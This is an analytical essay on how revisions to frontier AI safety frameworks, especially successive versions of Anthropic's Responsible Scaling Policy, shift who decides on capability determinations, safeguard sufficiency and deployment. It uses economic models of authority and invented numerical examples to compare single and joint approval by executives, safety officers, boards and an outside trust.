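# Revisions that change who decides under frontier AI safety frameworks

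## What does a safety framework decide, and who can hold the power to decide it?

In a safety framework, a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will identify severe risks from those models and what it will do about them. The risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that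 tests AI models.

Safety frameworks are mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the most detailed voluntary risk management that AI companies practise, and adds that outsiders have done little to check compliance so far.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and accountability provisions in all twelve. Those provisions range from naming a final decision-maker to promising in general terms that someone will be responsible for each risk.

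### If this capability, then these safeguards

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer on the idea, explains that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development until they are. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires that the developer deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store the model's weights only if a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and a thief could run them with the protections stripped out. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should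 neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Part of the appeal is that people can sign the same promise even if they disagree about when such a capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon get early protections, while anyone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing.

But somebody has to judge whether each half of the conditional holds. Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence, invented for illustration:

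> The company may deploy a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon only if the safety committee finds the safeguards sufficient.

### The judgements inside the conditional

The *capability determination* is the decision about whether a model has the dangerous capability, and nobody can settle it by direct experiment. The Carnegie Endowment describes an ideal test that would give reasonably talented amateurs some money, some time and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Developers instead run easier tests, most often biology or chemistry questions, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the harder task. However, a model might fail only for lack of better prompting or extra tools, or may pass because it memorised similar questions. Once models pass the easier tests, developers can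 no longer use those tests to rule out the dangerous capability.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied stronger protections as a precaution. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In the same notice, it conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

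Some developers deal with the uncertainty by requiring proof that a model is below a threshold. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic (2024) required staff to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, and committed to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if they could not. Whoever made the determination was therefore judging whether a written case was convincing.

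*Safeguard sufficiency* is the judgement that the protections are adequate for what the model can do. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to break the protections. Anthropic's 2024 test for its stronger deployment standard required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently. Someone still had to decide how unlikely was enough, what counted as consistently, and which attackers to consider. Even if a red team finds no weakness, one may still exist, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

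The *deployment decision* is whether to put the model into use, outside the company or among its own staff and systems. It usually follows from the other two judgements, but it can involve other considerations. At Microsoft, according to extracts METR collected, a recommendation to deploy must also include an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An executive can always decline to release a model that has passed every test.

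Developers do not always separate these three decisions. Anthropic's 2024 policy had one procedure headed "Capability Decision" and another headed "Safeguards Decision", and each also covered deployment questions. OpenAI's first framework (OpenAI, 2023) gave each model a post-mitigation score, which rated its risk with protections in place, and allowed deployment only if the score was "medium" or below. Whoever sets such a score judges capability and safeguards together, and comes close to deciding on deployment too.

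Under the invented clause, the safety committee decides only whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause assigns nobody to determine the model's capabilities, and the word "may" leaves the deployment decision open. Decisions that a framework does not assign normally stay with management, and ultimately with the chief executive.

Two further powers govern these judgements, and one is the power to interpret the text. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1 to say that it meant the overall rate of progress. The two need not double at the same time, so until the correction, anyone with authority to interpret the policy could have decided whether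 a model counted as dangerous by choosing one reading over the other.

The other is the power to amend the framework. Someone who can raise a threshold doesn't need to rule that a model has stayed below it. Developers amend their frameworks often, though mostly in small ways. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its ninth version in under three years.

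### Who can hold a right, and how strong it can be

Five kinds of people or bodies usually hold the power to decide. A designated safety officer, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is an employee responsible for carrying out the framework. An internal advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, includes staff from several teams who review the evidence. The chief executive runs the company and answers for its revenue as well as its safety. A board of directors, or a committee of the board, supervises the chief executive but depends heavily on information from management. An outside trust or reviewer is independent of management. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board.

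Sometimes a model's risk rating determines who has the power to approve it. In NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model with a risk score of four needs approval from the leader of a business unit, while one with a score of five needs approval from an independent committee. The person who scores a model therefore also determines whether it needs the committee's approval.

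What a holder can do with a right varies more than the list of holders does. A few words are enough to move the safety committee from one end of the scale to the other:

| Decision right, weakest first | Wording that would give it to the safety committee | What the committee can do if it thinks the safeguards are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Be told afterwards | "The chief executive finds the safeguards sufficient and informs the safety committee after deployment" | Complain about a release that has already happened |
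| Be told beforehand | "... and informs the safety committee before deployment" | Object while there is still time, with no right to a hearing |
| Be consulted | "The chief executive, having consulted the safety committee, finds ..." | Put its view to someone who must hear it |
| Recommend | "The chief executive, having received the safety committee's recommendation, finds ..." | Put a formal position in front of the decider |
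| Approve jointly | "The chief executive and the safety committee both find ..." | Withhold agreement, which stops the release |
| Decide | "The safety committee finds ..." | Find them insufficient, which settles the point |
| Reverse | "The chief executive finds ...; the safety committee may reverse that finding" | Overturn the decision |

The order is rough. A right to reverse ranks first because it overrides anyone else's decision, but it is of little use to a holder who never hears of the decision or hears too late. Timing matters because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded. OpenAI recognised in 2023 that its board might not hear of decisions, so when it gave the board the power to reverse them, it also promised to send the relevant documents without the board having to ask.

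Joint approval gives each party a veto unless there is a rule for breaking ties. A right to recommend protects its holder only if the decision-maker must wait for the recommendation. OpenAI's advisory group lacked this protection under the 2023 framework because leadership could decide without its recommendation. The right to propose controls what comes up for decision but settles nothing, so it does not fit on the scale. It matters most when the proposal is to amend the framework itself.

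### One clause, redrafted

Now suppose the company revises the invented clause:

> The company may deploy a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon only if the chief executive, after consulting the safety committee, finds the safeguards sufficient.

The capability threshold and the required protections are the same in both versions. Each version applies to a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and each requires sufficient safeguards.

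The chief executive now decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, a decision that used to belong to the committee. The committee has dropped three places on the scale, to being consulted. Under the old text, it could stop a release by finding the safeguards insufficient or by making no finding until it had seen more tests. Now the chief executive can listen to its objections and go ahead, so the committee has lost its veto and the chief executive controls the timetable. The chief executive also decides what "sufficient" means in practice, because the clause gives nobody else the job of interpreting the word.

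The revision gives the chief executive one new power, which is to release a model that the committee would have stopped. A chief executive who thought the committee too lax could already hold a model back, because the old text made the committee's finding a condition of release but didn't require release once that condition was met. If the chief executive also makes the deployment decision, as will happen where the framework assigns it to nobody, a release that used to need the agreement of both the committee and the chief executive now needs only the chief executive's.

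The revision does not change who makes the capability determination, who can amend the framework, or what rights the board has. The new wording does not specify whether the chief executive must give reasons, whether anyone records the committee's view, or whether the board hears of a disagreement. None of this makes the new text worse in itself, since a particular chief executive may be more cautious than a particular committee.

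### Text, person and practice

An *authority shift* is a revision that changes who holds a decision right, when the holder exercises it, or what it allows the holder to do. The redrafted clause is an example. Two other kinds of change can have much the same effect without altering the document.

A company can change who decides without amending its framework by appointing new people to the safety committee. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, membership of the advisory group would rotate yearly, the chair would also rotate, and the company's leadership would make the appointments in consultation with the board. A chief executive with that power could get much of what the redrafted clause offers by choosing a more agreeable committee. The chief executive could also change the decider by delegating, because the framework defined "leadership", the default decision-maker, as the chief executive or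 someone the chief executive designates.

Practice can also change while the text and the people stay the same. The safety committee might start signing findings drafted by the chief executive's staff, or meeting only after the company has announced a launch date. In a milder case, Anthropic disclosed in an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy that it had replaced the placeholder tasks the policy named for testing a model's autonomy. One reading of an ambiguous passage required the company to amend the policy first. Anthropic thought the new tests were stronger and the risk minimal, and it clarified the passage in the next version. It may well have been right about the tests, but on the stricter reading it had treated a change to the policy as an ordinary choice about testing.

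These changes leave different traces. A change in the text shows up when someone compares versions, and Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several of its revisions. The company may announce a new post-holder. Outsiders usually can't see a change in practice until the company or one of its employees reports it. The text can also lag behind the practice. If the safety committee had deferred to the chief executive for a year before the redraft, the new clause would have put an existing habit into writing, and comparing versions wouldn't show when the power had actually shifted.

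## Why would a new decider matter if the thresholds stay the same?

If everyone read a threshold the same way, it wouldn't matter who applied it. A few provisions in safety frameworks are nearly that clear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, required comprehensive testing of a model that was at least four times ahead of the last fully tested model in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work also triggered the tests, and Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure. Engineers might dispute a compute estimate, but a new decider would seldom change the answer.

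The wording was much looser on how to act on the test results. As in the 2024 version, a model had to be "sufficiently far" below a threshold to keep its existing safeguards. If it needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company promised to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Neither phrase is defined by a number, so two conscientious people could set different limits.

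Sharper wording would help only partly, because the evidence is unclear too. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, Anthropic could not say whether the risk was low or high even after a longer laboratory trial, partly because more powerful models come out before such a study ends. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards, but a decider more tolerant of error could have judged from the same results that the case for safety was good enough.

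### The same threshold with two deciders

An invented example shows how much this tolerance can matter. Suppose a developer gives every new model a single test. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. One model in five is dangerous. The framework lets the developer release a model if the probability that it is dangerous is "acceptable".

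Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A score of *s* multiplies those odds by e^(2*s* − 2), which is the height of the dangerous models' curve at that score divided by the height of the safe models' curve. A score of 1, halfway between the averages, leaves the probability unchanged. A decider who accepts a probability of danger of up to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, can clear any model that scores below about 0.59. A decider who accepts up to 50% can clear any model that scores below about 1.69.

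| Highest probability of danger the decider accepts | Cut-off score | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.60 | 0.5% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 1.69 | 38% | 4.5% |

The strict decider accepts 10% and the lenient one accepts 50%. Out of a thousand models, 200 are dangerous, and the strict decider releases 16 of them while the lenient one releases 76. Someone comparing the framework before and after a handover between them would find the same test and threshold.

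Two careful, honest deciders can accept different chances of danger because they weigh the possible mistakes differently. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm will release a model up to the point where the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm of releasing a dangerous model, equals the chance that it is safe, multiplied by the harm of blocking a safe one. Accepting a 10% chance of danger treats releasing a dangerous model as nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, and accepting 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Even nine to one looks low for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. The two mistakes also hurt different people. Blocking a safe model deprives the company of revenue and its customers of a useful product, while releasing a dangerous one mostly harms outsiders. An executive who answers for revenue tends to feel the loss from blocking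 more directly than a safety committee does, though some executives will be stricter than the committee.

The example doesn't show that the strict decider is right, since blocking 28% of safe models is a real drawback and the correct tolerance depends on how bad the danger is. The large gap between the two deciders also depends on the test being poor. If dangerous models averaged 4 instead of 2, the strict decider would clear 1.4% of them and the lenient one 4.9%, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to less than 4. A change of decider therefore matters most when tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, which Anthropic says is currently the case in biology.

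### One approval or two

The redrafted clause replaced the decider and reduced the number of people who had to agree before a release. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this kind of change in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They assume that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and examine how the arrangement of the judges affects the mistakes that get through.

In a 1985 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy, in which two bureaus must both accept a project, with what they call a polyarchy, in which either of two firms may accept it. If each judge accepts a given project with probability *p*, and the judges err independently, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the judges disagree, since one acceptance is enough in a polyarchy but not in a hierarchy. The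 polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, and it is the better choice only if projects with a split verdict are worth having on average. When a model might be catastrophically dangerous, going ahead on a split verdict usually won't be worth it.

Here is the invented example again with two lenient deciders. "Separate evidence" means each decider runs a test whose errors are independent of the other's.

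| Arrangement | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One lenient decider | 38% | 4.5% |
| Both must approve, separate evidence | 14% | 9% |
| Either may approve, separate evidence | 61% | 0.2% |
| Both must approve, same report read in the same way | 38% | 4.5% |

A revision that replaced "and" with "or" in the approval clause, letting either decider approve a release alone, would raise the share of dangerous models released from 14% to 61%. But if both deciders rely on the same report and read it the same way, requiring a second consent adds nothing, because any report that misleads one misleads the other. Most real arrangements probably fall between these two cases. A board committee's consent adds almost nothing if it sees only a summary written by management, and more if it has its own testers.

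The second approver can also matter without any new evidence if the two approvers tolerate different levels of risk. Suppose a strict safety committee and a lenient chief executive read the same report and must both approve. The chief executive would clear every model the committee would clear, so only the committee's cut-off matters, and 8% of dangerous models get through. If the committee loses its veto, 38% get through. If the chief executive is the strict one, removing the committee's veto changes nothing.

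Sah and Stiglitz also show that deciders adjust to the arrangement they are in. The lower bureau in a hierarchy knows that its decision will be checked, and the upper bureau knows that a check has already been made, so each sets a lower bar for approval than a firm in a polyarchy would. In the invented example, two lenient deciders with separate evidence who each adjusted to the other's check would raise their cut-off from 1.69 to about 2.02. Together they would then clear about 26% of dangerous models, compared with 38% for a single lenient decider, and would block slightly fewer safe models. The adjustment would remove half of the protection that the second approval would have added without it.

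More approvals also take time and money. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees and optimises both the number of members and the level of agreement required, so it gives no reason to add approvers indefinitely.

### Control over what the text leaves open

These calculations assume that somebody clearly holds the power to say what "acceptable" means. Economists call this kind of power a residual right of control. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. If new information then makes another print run profitable and the contract has no provision for one, the owner of the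 printing press decides whether it happens.

A safety framework has gaps because nobody can list in advance every pattern of test results that a future model might produce. For example, a framework may set a capability threshold without specifying what to do when biology tests give ambiguous results. A revision can leave every listed requirement unchanged and still transfer the power to decide such cases. As models' test results become more ambiguous, more of the important decisions will be of this kind.

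The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A printer cannot rewrite the contract alone, but a company can usually amend its own framework. Grossman and Hart also assume that the parties have the same information and can renegotiate freely, so they agree on an efficient print run whoever owns the press. The committee and the chief executive might bargain too, but the people a dangerous model would harm have no part in it.

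Another part of Grossman and Hart's theory applies better here. Who holds the residual rights affects what people do long before any dispute, because someone who won't control the outcome has less reason to invest in it. Grossman and Hart use this to explain why a company can lose by buying its supplier, since the supplier's manager may put less into the business after losing control of it. Similarly, safety staff who know that the chief executive will settle every doubtful case have less reason to spend months designing a test for such cases.

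### When a right to decide is worth something

The right to decide can be worth little to its holder. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for projects to propose. Either may fail to learn what the projects are worth. A superior who learns this picks the project she prefers. One who doesn't will approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse herself, so the subordinate has real authority without the formal right.

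Moving the formal right to decide changes the choice only when both parties are informed. If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, both are informed with probability *E* × *e*. A transfer can therefore alter more decisions when the party losing authority is better informed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety committee holds the right to decide and understands the evidence on 20% of models, while management understands it on 80%. Transferring the right to management can then alter 16% of the decisions. If the committee had its own testers and understood the evidence on 70% of models, the same transfer could alter 56% of them.

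Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions under which a superior keeps formal authority but loses real authority. One is overload, when she has too many decisions to learn much about any of them. Another is urgency, because the less time she has before a project loses its value, the less she investigates and the more likely she is to approve it unexamined. They note that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A safety committee that first hears of a model a week before launch is in much the same position.

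This suggests giving the decision to whoever knows the most. A superior who keeps the decision must rely on what the informed person tells her, and that person may slant the account if he has a stake in the outcome. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that she does better to hand over the decision entirely if their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme.

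The finding about vetoes is open to dispute. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which a veto beats delegation for any feasible conflict of interest, provided that the veto makes the informed party drop poor proposals he would otherwise have carried out, and that such proposals are likely enough. Safety frameworks seem to fit that condition well, because much of the purpose of requiring approval is to deter staff from bringing forward a model with weak safeguards.

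Dessein's argument also does not single out the chief executive. The people who ran the tests generally know most about what a model can do, while the chief executive knows more about customers, competitors and money. Delegating to the best informed would therefore let the testers determine the model's capabilities, and perhaps let the red team and the engineers who built the safeguards judge whether they are sufficient. The chief executive has a better claim to the deployment decision, where commercial knowledge matters. But revenue and safety are also most likely to conflict in that decision, and Dessein's case for delegation weakens as the conflict grows.

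### Are formal rights empty if the chief executive runs the company?

Anyone who has worked in a large organisation may find this attention to decision rights naive. A safety committee has the formal power to stop a release, but its members work for the chief executive, who influences their pay, can move them to other jobs and often chooses their successors. Management writes the reports they read and sets their timetable. A member who objects risks her career over a judgement that nobody can prove, and if the company overrides her and nothing bad happens, she will seem to have been wrong. A committee in this position approves what it receives, so a revision that removes its formal power changes nothing in practice.

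Aghion and Tirole consider this pattern common. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards and that top executives may dominate those boards. Even the power to remove a chief executive can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days. On this view, someone studying a framework should ask who is afraid of whom rather than focus on its wording.

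A new decider would matter partly because an uninformed committee with a veto has more power than this account allows. In Aghion and Tirole's main model, an uninformed superior rubber-stamps proposals because she is assumed to prefer any serious proposal to none. In a footnote, they consider a case where one possible project would cause her a loss. She can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out that project. A safety committee can do the same by withholding its finding until management produces evidence that the safeguards work. The tactic needs evidence that the committee can check for itself, so it works better with test logs than with a manager's impressions. It also needs a veto, which the committee lacks under the redrafted clause, since the chief executive only has to consult it and can stop listening at any point.

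A veto can also have an effect without anyone using it. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since people don't propose what they expect to be rejected. A committee that has never blocked a model may approve every model regardless of its safeguards, or staff may fix weak safeguards before the committee reviews them, and its voting record would be the same in both cases.

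Over time, the formal right to decide also affects who knows what. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who gives away that right puts less effort into becoming informed, and the subordinate who receives it puts in more. A committee reduced to giving advice has less reason to maintain its own testers, and after a few years it may know too little for its advice to influence decisions. But subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's may tell her less when she can overrule them. So a committee with a veto may receive less informative reports than one without it, unless the framework also requires management to hand over the evidence.

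The objection holds for committees that lack independent information, secure positions and time. Taking the decision away from such a committee changes little in the short run, because the real loss happened when it was left without them. But these conditions vary between companies and can change, sometimes quickly, when a company appoints a stubborn committee member or hires an outside tester. A formal veto gives such people a power they can use. It also means that a determined chief executive has to break the framework openly, whereas the revised text would let him do the same thing while complying. Accident inquiries and studies of bank risk managers are better evidence than these models of how often real committees use such powers.

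### Would one person decide faster and answer for the result?

The other objection is that authority should be concentrated. AI companies make decisions under time pressure, and a delay can cause harm if the new model fixes a weakness in the old one. Committees are slow, and they spread the blame so widely that nobody feels responsible. The board, the press and the courts can more easily hold a single chief executive responsible. Someone also has to weigh the benefits of a safe model against the risks of a dangerous one, and a body whose only job is safety has little reason to consider the benefits. In the invented example, adding a second lenient decider with separate evidence doubled the share of safe models blocked.

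Theory also supports this view. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of monitoring, each may leave the work to the others, and total monitoring can fall. Dessein's *Why a Group Needs a Leader* compares a committee that decides by majority vote with one whose leader decides after an open discussion. Giving the leader authority reduces self-serving argument and often produces better decisions. Similarly, two approvers set a lower bar when they know about each other, since each feels less responsible than a single decider would.

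The speed argument against joint approval is weaker than it looks, because joint approval slows down releases but speeds up refusals. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that requiring every judge to accept a project lets any one of them veto it. A framework can also let either party order a model's withdrawal, and can include a quick procedure for releases that fix a known danger. Ordinary products would still be released later, which has a commercial cost that is sometimes large.

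Accountability works by punishing bad decisions afterwards, which can't undo a catastrophe. It also requires someone with the power to punish and the information to know when. A chief executive answers to a board that depends on management for much of its information, and to investors who notice lost revenue sooner than they notice a risk that hasn't yet materialised.

Concentrating authority also makes more depend on who holds the job. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A related problem arises with releases. In the invented example, if any decider is equally likely to be strict or lenient, a single decider will clear 23% of dangerous models on average, and 38% if lenient. If two independently chosen deciders must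 both approve, the rate reaches 38% only when both are lenient, which happens one time in four. The average falls to about 15%, even though both deciders read the same report. But the company also blocks about 22% of safe models instead of 16%. Much of the protection from a second decider disappears if the chief executive picks that person.

A single named decider would probably do better than a large committee whose members all rely on the same report and work for the same employer, because such a committee adds delay and dilutes responsibility without adding much evidence. A useful safeguard for a single decider, based on Dessein's model, is a "right to voice", in which someone else runs the discussion. The case for concentrating authority is much weaker against a second approver who has independent evidence, has a lower tolerance for risk or was appointed separately. A chief executive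 has the best claim to sole authority once somebody else has found a model safe enough to release, because the remaining questions are mostly commercial.

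## How has Anthropic changed who decides under its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Since October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have made the main safety decisions under the policy. The board no longer approves the tests. The policy also no longer guarantees that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) will hear of a deployment decision before the company acts on it. The trust has, however, gained several powers of its own.

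The changelog that Anthropic attaches to version 3.4 covers all nine versions.

| Version | In force from | Who decides, hears or can object | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Board approves the policy and the tests named in it | First set |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Chief executive and RSO judge a written case; board stops approving tests | AI research threshold added; autonomy threshold reduced to a checkpoint |
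| 2.1 | March 2025 | No change | Weapons threshold added; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No change | No change, but a narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Same two people judge a periodic Risk Report; board and LTBT must approve in one special case | Moved into recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Use of staff feedback revised | AI research threshold redefined |
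| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | LTBT gains powers over outside review | No change |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | No change | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer staff receive the unredacted report | AI research threshold revised again |

Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's share offering, Zinner (2026) found nothing on the company's policy page later than the August Risk Report.

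### From tests the board approved to a case the executives judge

Version 1.0 specified the tests for whether a model had become dangerous, and only the board could change the document, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors therefore set the tests before anyone knew how a particular model would score. Under one threshold, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running automatically required a higher safety standard. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported to the board and the trust each quarter, had to make sure the company kept its commitments.

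Version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether the case succeeded and settled any questions about deployment. Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required.

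Anthropic's conduct supports that explanation, since it had already replaced some of the named tests without first amending the policy. A board that meets a few times a year can't keep up with a testing team. This is a reason to let technical staff choose the tests, but it doesn't settle who should judge the results. Anthropic could have given staff that choice and still asked the directors to approve the conclusions, or at least the standard of proof.

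In the same revision, Anthropic made the self-copying threshold a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that these capabilities, at the level it first set, didn't need the higher standard. A model that reached the checkpoint would get more testing, and the company would speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. Reaching the threshold no longer triggered the higher standard automatically, and applying it became a matter of judgement.

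Under version 2, if the chief executive and the RSO decided to deploy, they had to share the decision, the underlying report and the feedback on it with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Neither body could stop the release under the policy, but the board would have known in time to use its ordinary power over the chief executive.

### The same two people, with a larger question

Version 2 kept Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the safeguards were adequate, and the policy barred release if they were not satisfied. Version 3.0 removed that limit. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the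 developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

Each Risk Report must instead explain whether, and why, the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. That question is much broader than whether a set of safeguards meets a standard. The two executives who decide can go ahead even if they conclude that the safeguards fall short, as long as they think the benefits justify the risks. The same two executives decide in both versions of the policy, but the newer one settles less in advance, so they hold more of what Grossman and Hart call residual rights.

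The timing of the reports also changed. Version 2 tied its reports to decisions about particular models. A Risk Report appears every three to six months and covers all the models Anthropic has publicly released by a given date and some it uses only internally. Anthropic has therefore already made many of the decisions the report describes. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but version 3.4 sets no procedure for approving that analysis. The closest provision is the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions."

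### How a Risk Report gets approved

Version 3.4 sets out the following steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company collects criticism from staff, and usually from outside experts it trusts.
3. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle "any downstream deployment or development plans".
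4. After approving the report, the two "promptly share" their decisions, the report and the staff feedback with the board and the LTBT.
5. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

Step 4 replaces the old promise to tell the board and the trust before moving forward. The new wording does not prevent a deployment between the approval and the notice, or even before the approval. On the scale of decision rights, both bodies move from being told beforehand to being told afterwards, with "promptly" as the only limit. No changelog entry after version 3.0 mentions the change, so it almost certainly arrived with the February 2026 rewrite.

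Step 3 requires two people to agree, but how much protection that adds depends on who the RSO is. Sam McCandlish, the first RSO, and Jared Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, are both Anthropic co-founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the revised prospectus, lists Kaplan with about 242 million shares and Amodei, the chief executive, with about 245 million. A co-founder with a stake that large is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but he also loses about as much as the chief executive when a delayed model hurts the share price. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

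Beyond this joint vote, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying the policy out, receives reports of non-compliance, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This last duty matters most when the policy sets a condition without specifying who decides whether it is met.

### Who decides that the trust must be asked?

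Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a developer's models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic may accept a high absolute risk on this ground, but step 5 then requires further approval from both the board and the trust. On a natural reading, either could refuse, so the trust has a veto over a release justified this way.

This is a gain for the trust. A footnote in the version 2 policies allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, but did not specify who would decide. If Anthropic had amended the policy to lower them, the board would have had to approve the change, while the trust would only have been consulted.

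But nobody is assigned to decide when marginal risk plays a "major role". Suppose a report concludes that a model could help a well-funded group build a weapon, that a rival's model offers much the same help, and that the new model will also be valuable to people building defences. Four parties have to approve the release if the report justifies it mainly by the rival's model, but only two if the report relies mainly on the defensive benefits and mentions the rival as a supporting point. The RSO has the power to interpret the policy, and the RSO and the chief executive approve the report, so the two people whose authority step 5 limits are the most likely to decide whether that step applies.

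The policy uses different tests for when a report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and when it needs extra approvals. A full comparison is required if the company justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, but the extra approvals apply only if that analysis plays a "major role". A report could therefore include the full comparison and still need approval from only the two executives.

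The board and the trust receive the report and can dispute how the executives classified it, staff can report a breach, and an outside firm reviews compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year. These checks all come after the executives have made their choice. Anthropic handles a similar problem better elsewhere in the policy. It must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, and the omission counts as important if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks so. Applying the same rule to step 5 would let the trust insist on its own vote.

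### More power for the trust, fewer readers among the staff

Version 3.2, of April 2026, gave the trust more authority but changed no capability thresholds. According to Anthropic's summary, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and has a right to regular briefings. The company must conduct any review the trust requests, though the review may be private.

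None of these powers lets the trust decide that a model is too dangerous, but they increase its real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the trust can now bring in an expert whom management did not choose alone. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report almost unredacted.

The outside review may come too late to inform the trust's vote. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and then have thirty days to comment. Anthropic has said it will try to have the review finished before the vote, and may require this later.

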